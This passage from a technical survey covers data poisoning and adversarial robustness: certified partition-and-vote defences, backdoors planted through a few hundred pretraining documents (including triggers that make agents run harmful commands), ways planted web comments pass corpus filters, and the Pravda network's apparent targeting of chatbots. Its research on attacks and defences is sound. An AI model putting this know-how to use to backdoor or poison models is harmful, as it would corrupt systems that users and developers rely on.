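If the attacker can add at most t records, every class with a finite VC dimension, including linear rules, becomes learnable again. Blum and colleagues split the data at random into 10t + 1 blocks, run ERM on each block and take a majority vote of the resulting rules. At most t blocks contain a poisoned record. If the vote is wrong about an applicant, at least 5t + 1 rules are wrong, and at least 4t + 1 of those come from clean blocks. An applicant is therefore attackable only if about 40% of the rules would be wrong without any attack. If each clean rule errs on a share ε′ of applicants, the attackable share is at most 2.5ε′.

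The total sample size is of order dt/ε, up to logarithms, and for some classes no learner can do better. For the lender's linear rules (d = 11), with ten added records and a rate of 1%, dt/ε is 11,000. The argument doesn't use the added labels, so the vote protects equally well against false ones. Knowing that all the added labels are true therefore doesn't help the learner in the worst case when the attacker's budget is fixed.

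The attacker may instead be able to replace a share β of the records. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that the best achievable error is then of order dβ when β is small. Under untargeted nasty noise, a fixed rule could keep the error to 2β whatever d was, so targeting raises the error by a factor of about d. With d = 11, the lender's error is of the order of 1% if the attacker replaces 0.1% of the records, and the guarantee is worthless if the attacker replaces 5%.

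Attacks can do more damage when no rule in H is perfect. Suppose all applicants have identical forms and a share p of them repay. A sensible deterministic learner refuses everybody when p is low and approves everybody when p is high. When p is near the value where the learner switches, an attacker can force either decision by changing on the order of √m records, up to logarithmic factors. The attacker makes the learner approve each defaulter and refuse each repayer, so it is always wrong, while the best fixed rule is wrong at most half the time. Hanneke and colleagues used an argument of this kind to show that no deterministic learner can guarantee less than twice the error of the best rule. They left open whether a randomised learner could.

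Randomness helps if the attacker can't see it. Gao and colleagues train on a random subsample of about √(m/b) records, where m is the total number of records and b is the number the attacker can replace. If m is a million and b is 100, the subsample has 100 records and at most a 1% chance of including a poisoned one. This works only if 100 records are enough to learn from.

Gao and colleagues found in experiments that convolutional neural networks, which had high ordinary accuracy, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning than simpler models. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways to limit overfitting, didn't help. The networks may be more vulnerable because a model that fits its training data closely is easier to mislead at a chosen point.

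### Certificates of stability

A low attackable rate means that most of the lender's decisions are safe but doesn't identify which ones, whereas a certificate applies to a specific decision. Levine and Feizi (2020) had already used splitting and voting in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to produce certificates against the addition and removal of any records.

Levine and Feizi's method assigns each record to one of k groups using a hash, a fixed calculation on that record's contents alone. A separate model trains on each group, and the models' majority vote is the final prediction. Adding or removing a record changes only one group, and so at most one vote. The hash must not depend on other records, because otherwise one insertion could move many clean records into new groups. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records in each group and fix the random seed.

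Suppose 1,000 models vote on an application, with 620 for approval and 380 for refusal. Each changed vote narrows the 240-vote gap by two, so approval still leads by 501 to 499 after 119 changes and ties after 120. If ties go to approval, the certificate covers 120 added or removed records; otherwise, it covers 119. Replacing a record counts as one removal and one addition, which can affect two groups, so the certificate covers about 60 replacements.

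The calculation makes the worst-case assumption that a single poisoned record can reverse any model's vote. It also caps the certificate at k/2. A larger k raises the cap, but each model then trains on fewer records and is less accurate, which narrows the gap between the votes.

Later work divides the records in other ways. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger certificates by using each record to train several models, in a fixed pattern. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), bagging's guarantees hold only with high probability because its subsets are random.

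Defences against general attacks may have little room left to improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction needs at least n clean records, a training set of N records can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, partition-and-vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models need no more data than the most data-efficient learner.

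### Certificates of correctness

A stable decision can still be wrong. Balcan and colleagues point out that a learner that always predicts negative is perfectly stable, because poisoning never changes its predictions. Their robustly-reliable learners certify that the prediction is correct.

For each applicant x, such a learner outputs a pair (y, η). The label y is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to H and the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the records. The guarantee holds even if the attacker aimed every corrupted record at x.

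The true rule agrees with every honest record, so if at most a share η of the records are corrupt, the true rule's error rate on the data is at most η. It is therefore among the rules in H with an error rate of at most η. If the learner finds that all of these rules give x the same label, that label is correct.

ERM can do this check without listing the rules. Suppose there are 1,000 records. The learner adds 1,001 copies of the applicant, labelled as repaying, and runs ERM. Getting the copies wrong would add more errors than getting every real record wrong, so ERM returns the best rule that approves this applicant. The learner then repeats the run with the copies labelled as defaulting. If the best approving rule is wrong about 12 real records and the best refusing rule about 47, the learner approves the applicant, with a tolerated corruption of 46 records, or 4.6%. If 46 or fewer records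 are corrupt, the true rule makes at most 46 errors, so it must approve the applicant, because every refusing rule makes at least 47. If the two error counts are equal, the learner abstains.

No learner that gives this kind of guarantee can certify more. Suppose some rule differs from the true one on x and on at most a share 2η of the honest records. The attacker can relabel half of the records on which the two rules differ, so that the data fit both rules equally well. Whichever label the learner certified for x would then be wrong if the other rule were true. A learner can therefore certify a tolerance of η at x only if every rule within 2η of the true one gives x the same label. Balcan and colleagues' learner does so at every point that meets this condition.

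How many applicants the learner can certify depends on the data. For linear rules and points spread evenly over a ball in n dimensions, the uncertified share is at most about π√n·(2η + ε), where ε is the sampling error. With nine features, 1% of the data poisoned and ε = 0.1%, the learner can certify over 80% of points. The bound weakens as the number of features grows, and at these values of η and ε it no longer guarantees that the learner can certify any points once there are 230 or more features.

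An attacker who can't force a certified mistake may still be able to force an abstention. For a lender, an abstention means sending the application to a person, which costs money but doesn't approve the bad loan.

### Flexible hypothesis classes

Correctness certificates are rarely possible with the models people use most often. If two rules in H both fit the data perfectly but disagree about x, the learner has to abstain on x. A large neural network can fit almost any labels, so for almost every new applicant, some perfectly fitting rule approves and another refuses. The learner would therefore almost always abstain, even with no poisoning.

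Blum and Saless (2025) respond by ranking rules by complexity in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, first posted in 2024. Their learner takes an applicant and a limit b on the number of poisoned records, and returns a label y with two complexity levels, c_low and c_high. Some rule of complexity c_low gives the applicant the label y and makes at most b mistakes on the data. Every rule that gives the applicant a different label and makes at most b mistakes has complexity at least c_high. The label is therefore correct if at most b records are poisoned and the true rule has complexity below c_high.

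In one example, the data lie on a line, and a rule's complexity is the number of times it switches between positive and negative. For one test point, with no poisoning allowed, the learner returns "positive" with complexity levels 7 and 9. Allowing two poisoned records lowers the levels to 3 and 5. A user who believes the true rule switches at most four times and at most two records are false can rely on the positive label. If seven poisoned records are allowed, the answer becomes "negative", because a rule that labels every point negative makes only seven mistakes.

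If the true rule switches c times and enough of the population lies on each side of every switch, the learner can certify all but a share ε of points with about (b + 1)c/ε clean records, up to logarithmic factors. For four switches, nine poisoned records and ε = 0.01, that is about 4,000 clean records. This is enough because, with b + 1 clean records close to each side of a switch, a rule that ignores the switch makes too many mistakes to qualify.

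Another of their measures works for arbitrary rules in many dimensions. Under it, a rule is simple for a given applicant if the applicant is far from the rule's decision boundary. The learner then only has to compare the applicant's distances to the (b + 1)th nearest repayer and the (b + 1)th nearest defaulter.

In this model the attacker can only add records, and adding none is the most effective way to limit what the learner can certify. The learner must already allow for every rule with at most b mistakes, and extra records can only eliminate some of those rules. The possibility of an attack therefore reduces what the lender can certify even if no attack takes place.

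The approach can handle flexible classes because the user supplies a limit on the complexity of the true rule. This may be reasonable for a one-dimensional rule, but it's hard to see how anyone would justify a particular limit for a neural network. Computing the answer can also be slow, because the general method, like Balcan and colleagues', needs a new optimisation for each test point. Blum and Saless found fast algorithms for several complexity measures, but for one based on the margin around all the data, the problem is NP-hard with three or more classes.

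### How large certified budgets are

Levine and Feizi tested partition-and-vote on three standard image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs, and small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). The budgets below are the largest at which the method both correctly classified and certified at least half of the test images. The attacker could use the whole budget against each image separately.

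| Training images | Attack | Models | Accuracy without attack | Certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | Add or remove images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | Flip labels | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | Add or remove images | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | Flip labels | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Add or remove images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
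| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

The nine images for CIFAR-10 are 0.018% of the training set, and 70% accuracy is poor for that dataset. With 1,000 models, each had only 50 images to learn from, and accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the 50% requirement could not be met for any number of poisoned images. Label flips are easier to resist because the attacker doesn't change the images. Every model can therefore use features learned from all 50,000 images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models.

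Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, question whether so many models are necessary. They calculate how many flipped labels each model can withstand, rather than assuming that one flip can reverse its vote. They then find the fewest flips an attacker would need to change enough votes to alter the ensemble's prediction. With one type of model on CIFAR-10, ten partitions gave a median certificate of 219 flips and 1,000 partitions gave 173. On MNIST, 12 partitions gave 356 and 1,200 gave 82.

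These medians cover only correctly classified images, which is an easier standard than Levine and Feizi's. Even so, 219 is still below the earlier median of 392 for CIFAR-10. The new result is therefore useful as evidence about how finely to divide the data for a given type of model.

A single undivided model did better than voting models on the most robust images. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used one to certify some CIFAR-10 predictions against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas 1,000 voting models can't certify any prediction against more than 500. The certificates are easy to calculate because the model's score for a class is a sum over the training images with that label, each weighted by its similarity to the test image, so the attacker's best plan is to flip the most influential labels first. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate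 for real ones.

Predictions are even harder to certify when the data contain links between records. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks that classify items partly by their connections, such as papers that cite one another. Labels and links are both scarce, so when an attacker can poison both, the data can be split into only about ten parts, and the method then certifies hardly any predictions against even one poisoned label or link.

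## Poisoned documents in language model training

Large language models train on far more data than CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and most of it is text copied from the public web, where anyone can publish. Theoretical work usually assumes that the attacker controls some fraction of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that fraction, someone who can plant only a few hundred documents becomes harmless as the collection grows, but more data offers no protection if success depends on the number of poisoned documents.

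Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations, to turn the model into a usable assistant. An outsider can influence the pretraining data most easily.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested data poisoning with a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. If the attack worked, the trained model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

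Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on a corpus of about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, and also trained the two smallest sizes on corpora half and twice as large. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus, three with 250 and three with 500.

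The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the larger models' extra clean text made no visible difference to the attack.

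In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model, mattered more than dataset size. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

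Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. Ordinary pretraining text weakened the German one slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread through the data. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers worked much faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the success rate to below 30%, and similar fine-tuning brought it close to zero in Pythia. But a developer would have to know what the attacker planted to write these examples, because they directly contradict the planted behaviour.

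Writing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and a model with 13 billion parameters is far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues also did not give their pretrained models the full sequence of training that a commercial product gets.

### When the share matters after all

*TARE* (2026) reproduced the result with different software on a model of 410 million parameters. The backdoor worked fully at 250 documents in all three runs, and adding more did not make it stronger. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complicated behaviour in 161 fine-tuning runs. It again found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, but the attack needed at least 750.

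Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on data containing a backdoor meant to make them run a harmful command. They then used clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size never produced the harmful command. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly half a million documents, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. For a single try, the first figure drops to 50.9%.

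So the number of poisoned documents needed is not always 250. It's less clear whether a harder behaviour needs a larger fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. Hu and colleagues planted 50,000 documents in each of three corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, each sized to the model trained on it. The success rates over 32 tries were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. These results fit neither rule, though each comes from a single run.

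For some kinds of poisoning, the share clearly matters. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, fine-tuned models on data that subtly favoured a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, without any trigger. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had as much effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured damage to a model's general quality instead. If ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, they found that perplexity on clean text rises by a proportion of about

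C·ε^a,

where a is not a whole number and changes with model size and training time. They also proved that a would generally be 2 if the training objective varied smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum, so something less regular must be going on.

A plausible explanation for the split is that training on clean data only removes behaviour that the data contradicts. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to ignore it. A bias towards Catholicism shows up on ordinary prompts, where every clean example counteracts it.

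Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor on its own, yet create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature goes with the bad behaviour. Adding clean examples that share every feature except the trigger makes it clear that the trigger is the relevant one.

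Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial theory. In their simplified model, an attacker who poisons a share π of one class needs a trigger of strength proportional to π^(−1/2) if the network's features are fixed, but only π^(−1/4) if they are learned. With learned features, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger about three times as strong, rather than ten times. Feature learning therefore makes small shares more dangerous, but this doesn't explain why the same trigger kept working in Souly and colleagues' experiments as the share fell.

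### What happens to guarantees stated as fractions

Under nasty noise, a fixed rule can keep its average error to 2β, which is 0.00032% if the corrupted share β is 0.00016%. The errors a backdoor causes easily stay below that limit, because almost no prompts in normal use contain the trigger.

The bound for targeted attacks, of order dβ, fares worse. The VC dimension d of a large neural network is typically at least comparable to its number of parameters. With 13 billion parameters and β at 0.00016%, dβ is around 20,000, and an error bound above 1 means nothing. (These theorems concern classification, so the comparison with text generation is loose.)

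Percentages can also mislead in safety tests. Suppose a developer poisons 0.00016% of a 600-million-parameter model's training tokens to test it. That is about 12 documents, and on Souly and colleagues' evidence the model should pass. The same percentage of the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus is 250 documents, which is enough to install the backdoor. To learn anything about the large model from the small test, the developer has to keep the number of poisoned documents the same.

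Partition-and-vote certificates guarantee a decision against a given number of poisoned documents, but they are hard to use for language models. With 1,000 voting models, certifying a decision against 250 added documents requires at least 751 models to agree. If the corpus of the 13-billion-parameter model is divided among them, each gets 260 million tokens, which suits a model of 13 million parameters. Total training compute need not rise, since each document trains only one model, but every answer requires running all 1,000, and each is a very weak language model. The models would also have to agree on each word, although most sentences can continue in many acceptable ways.

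The certificate's worst-case assumption about single documents is probably too pessimistic here, since even 100 poisoned documents failed in the experiments. Splitting the data may therefore protect against more poisoned documents than the certificate guarantees.

### Getting text into a training corpus

A planted page can affect a model only if it gets into the training corpus. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections, which are spread across many more sites. They replaced real comments in stored web pages with planted ones, then ran the pages through the tools that prepare a newer version of Dolma.

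| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives extraction of the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| It passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| It passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They posted nothing on live sites, though, and real sites may block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't show. Other developers' filters may also let through a larger or smaller share of poisoned documents.

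### Web pages written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a real case of mass publishing that may be aimed at language models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A month earlier, a research group called the American Sunlight Project had warned that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots more than human readers. The group calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

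NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in March 2025. The test used 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, The Decoder reported. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard chose stories it already knew the network was pushing, so 33% isn't the error rate for ordinary questions about the news. The result also doesn't show that anyone poisoned the training data, since a chatbot that searches the web can find a Pravda page while it composes an answer.

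Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming in a small audit. They attributed chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages. Both explanations can be true. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such voids.

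DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides more direct evidence about training data. Its audit of Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for open AI training, found content from the Pravda network and the Russian broadcaster RT. A major open-weights model could reproduce some of the propaganda almost word for word, so it had evidently trained on the text. For other models, presence in the archive is weaker evidence that they trained on the content, because filtering removes most pages before training.

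DFRLab also cites the 250-document result as a reason for concern, but that experiment trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Propaganda has to change answers to ordinary questions, and *Phantom Transfer* suggests that the share of poisoned documents matters there. The relevant share may be the share of pages on the same topic. If so, a few hundred pages would have little effect on a well-covered subject but a large effect in a data void, which would fit Alyukov and colleagues' explanation.

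### How well defences work

Filters remove most planted comments, but they remove most ordinary ones too. In Graf and colleagues' tests, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments survived all the filters, against 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Removing duplicate documents had no effect, probably because each planted comment was on a different page. Having a language model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do, removed gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

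The attack survived all eleven defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data, even when they told a filtering model exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, or had a model paraphrase every response. In most of these experiments every training example was poisoned, which is far more than an outsider could expect to poison in a web corpus, but the results show that inspecting examples one by one can miss a bias spread thinly over all of them.

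Later training on clean data weakened the effect of poisoning in one study but not in another. Graf and colleagues pretrained models to prefer one brand over another by poisoning 0.1% of the tokens. This raised the rate at which a 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the chosen brand by 19 percentage points, and clean fine-tuning cut the increase to 2.6 points. In a 65-million-parameter model, it cut the increase from 18.6 points to 7.4. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents persisted. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the more effective trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first round of clean fine-tuning and on 92.7% at the end, and larger models retained the backdoor better than smaller ones. The difference may again be that clean conversations contradict an open preference but never contain a hidden trigger.

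Both groups recommend keeping records of where text came from, so that developers can give less weight to anonymous pages or treat comments separately from articles. Neither measured how much this would help. Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments with corrupted photo sources suggest that it could help a lot, but one comment planted on each of 400 respectable sites would be hard to catch with their method.

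### Legal duties in the EU

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act deal with the integrity of training data for high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The provisions do not apply to language models as such. Article 10 requires providers to manage their data properly, including how they collect it and where it comes from. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

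Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. A lender that builds a credit-scoring system on somebody else's language model therefore has to consider how that model was made. Neither article specifies what number or share of poisoned documents a system must tolerate.

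These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force a few days earlier postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products.

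## Inputs altered after training

An attacker who can't change the training data can still change the inputs to the trained model. A fraudster might edit an application that would be rejected until the model accepts it, or someone might add faint noise to a photograph of a cat so that a classifier labels it a truck. Learning theorists describe the attacker's options with a perturbation set U(x), which contains every input the attacker could submit in place of x. For photographs, U(x) is often the set of all pictures in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount.

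The robust loss of a rule h on an example (x, y) is 1 if h misclassifies any point in U(x), and 0 otherwise. Its average is the robust risk:

R_U(h) = the probability that h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), when (x, y) comes from D.

The label y is always that of the original x, because editing a form doesn't make anyone repay.

### A cut-off under attack

Suppose a lender sees only each applicant's credit score. Everyone with a score of at least 620 repays, nobody else does, and an attacker can move any score by up to 10 points in either direction. A cut-off of 620 makes no errors on unaltered scores, but the attacker can get defaulters at 610 to 619 approved and repayers at 620 to 629 refused. If each score from 600 to 619 accounts for 0.2% of applicants and each score from 620 to 639 for 1%, these two groups make up 2% and 10% of applicants, so the robust risk is 12%.

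The lender can reduce the robust risk to 4% by lowering the cut-off to 610. The attacker then can't push any repayer below the cut-off, but can get all the defaulters from 600 to 619 approved. However, defaulters at 610 to 619 now get loans even without an attack, which raises the ordinary error from zero to 2%.

No rule of any kind can bring the robust risk below 4%. The attacker can move both a defaulter at 605 and a repayer at 625 to 615, where the rule has to treat them alike. Every defaulter from 600 to 619 has such a counterpart 20 points higher. If nobody scored between 610 and 629, the original cut-off would have a robust risk of zero. (Applicants acting in their own interest would only ever raise their scores, so the robust loss overstates the harm they can do.)

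### Why fitting the robust loss can fail

In robust PAC learning, the learner trains on uncorrupted records, knows U, and must find a rule whose robust risk is within ε of the lowest in H. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that for some H with a VC dimension of 1, every proper learner, meaning one that must return a rule from H, fails even with unlimited data. This includes the obvious method, robust ERM, which picks the rule in H with the fewest robust errors on the training data.

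The proof uses rules with hidden flaws. An example has 300 possible applicants, all of whom would repay, with perturbation sets that don't overlap. Each rule in H approves everything except 100 particular altered applications, one for each of 100 applicants, and these wrong rejections are its flaws. H contains a rule for every choice of 100 applicants, and no two rules share a flaw. Only 200 of the 300 people ever apply, so the rule whose flaws all belong to the other 100 has a robust risk of zero.

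Suppose the lender has records of 100 of these 200 real applicants. Robust ERM finds a rule with no flaws near those 100, so the rule's 100 flaws must be near the 200 people the lender hasn't seen. Only half of those people are real applicants. On average, 50 flaws are near real applicants, so an attacker can defeat the rule on 25% of the population. A larger version of the example creates the same problem for a lender with more records, and Montasser and colleagues combined versions of every size into a single class.

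The VC dimension stays at 1 because each flaw belongs to one rule. If two flaws belong to the same rule, no rule rejects just one of them, and if they belong to different rules, no rule rejects both. The VC dimension only measures how freely H can label fixed points, whereas the robust loss depends on every point in U(x).

A majority vote of any three rules in H solves the problem. No two rules share a flaw, so at least two of the three approve any given application, and the vote is right everywhere. The vote is not in H, since every rule in H has a flaw. Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner allowed to return such votes can robustly learn any class with a finite VC dimension, whatever U is. Their learner uses boosting, which trains rules one after another, each time concentrating on the examples that earlier rules got wrong.

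H can sometimes be learned even when its VC dimension is infinite. If the attacker can turn any application into any other, the only useful rules are to approve everyone or to refuse everyone. When one of these is right, a single record is enough to tell which, even if H contains every possible rule.

### No extra data in the worst case

The 2019 learner could need a number of records exponential in the VC dimension d. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently removed this exponential dependence. Both showed that if some rule in H has no robust errors, then for any U, robust learning needs no more records than ordinary PAC learning, up to a constant factor.

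Both learners are forms of bagging in which robust ERM produces the rules that vote. In its exact form, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner uses every possible subset of the records. In their proof, they remove one record at a time and check whether an attacker could alter that applicant into some z that the rules trained without the record get wrong by vote. If so, at least half of those rules are wrong about z, while every rule trained with the record is right. Suppose this happens for q of the m records, and fix one such z for each.

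1. Counting over all subsets of the data, at least one in 16 produces a rule that is wrong about at least q/5 of the fixed points.
2. When q is larger than d, rules from H can make at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q fixed points. At least one pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from a share of at least 1/(16·(eq/d)^d) of the subsets.
3. A subset can produce that pattern only if it leaves out every record whose point the rule gets wrong. At most a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do.

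Together these give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d, which is false once q reaches 60d, so the expected robust risk is at most about 60d/m. For the lender's linear rules (d = 11), about 66,000 records are enough to bring the risk down to 1%, if a linear rule with no robust errors exists. The proof handles the hidden flaws by fixing one altered input per record. The VC dimension then limits the number of ways the rules can label those inputs.

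Nobody can run robust ERM on every subset, but a random selection of subsets is enough. Montasser showed that for some classes the number of runs must still grow exponentially with d, however much data there is, whereas three runs of ERM are enough in ordinary PAC learning. For linear rules, the number of runs only has to grow in proportion to d.

Robustness can still require more data for a particular distribution. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that for certain pairs of Gaussian distributions in n dimensions, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy takes at least on the order of √n/ln n. The learner also has to know U, but according to *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), it realistically can't know which type of perturbation to expect.

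### Adversarial training

For neural networks, the usual way to approximate robust ERM is adversarial training:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example, search U(x) for an altered version on which the current network does badly, usually by following the gradient of the loss for a few steps.
3. Adjust the network so that it is more likely to give the altered versions their original labels.
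4. Repeat with the next batch.

The search can miss the worst alteration, so low loss in training doesn't prove the network is robust even on the training data. Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting, where further training reduces robust loss on the training data but lowers robust accuracy on new data. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote among several adversarially trained networks might help, though they ran no experiments.

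Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. This figure is an upper limit, since a better attack might find more errors. Stronger attacks have broken many defences that once looked sound. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean and robust accuracy of 186 models from a public leaderboard with the accuracy of ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image collections. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories, and ImageNet has 1,000.

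| Images | Largest change to each pixel value | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. With changes this small, attacks succeed on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures, including those the model gets wrong without an attack. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024.

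Part of the gap in clean accuracy arises because the best ordinary models use better architectures. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. In the credit example, some loss was unavoidable because the attacker could make defaulters and repayers look identical. People can still recognise photographs after changes this small, so this kind of overlap between classes probably doesn't explain most of the networks' errors.

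### Changes that preserve the label

Developers also train on altered copies when they expect no attack, a practice called data augmentation. For example, a rotated picture of a car still shows a car, so they add rotated copies to the training data with the label "car". *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) analysed data augmentation as ERM on the training data plus every transformed copy. It measured ordinary error on natural data, meaning data from D before anyone transforms it.

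Their main results require the transformations to form a group, so that anyone can combine or undo them, as with rotations. They also assume that transforming a natural example never changes its true label. The three settings differ in what H contains:

- **Invariantly realizable:** some rule in H is right about all natural data and all transformed copies of it.
- **Relaxed realizable:** some rule in H is right about all natural data, but it may be wrong about transformed copies that don't occur naturally.
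- **Agnostic:** H may contain no rule that is right about all natural data.

Augmentation helps in the invariantly realizable setting. Suppose there are 100 upright pictures, each with 360 rotated versions, and H can label all 36,000 images in every possible way, so its VC dimension is 36,000. With augmentation, labelling one version also labels the other 359, so the relevant number is 100. Shao and colleagues call this number the VC dimension across orbits, where an orbit is all the versions of one example. In general, it is the largest number of examples that H can label in every possible way when no two are versions of each other.

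Augmentation isn't always optimal, however, because it uses the transformations only on the training data. Suppose there are 200 upright pictures, and the only transformation turns a picture upside down. Each rule in H accepts exactly 100 of the upright pictures and rejects every upside-down one. The natural data consist only of the 100 upright pictures that the true rule rejects. After the learner has seen 50 of these, augmentation has to return a rule that accepts 100 of the 150 unseen upright pictures. On average, that rule wrongly accepts 33 of the 100 natural pictures.

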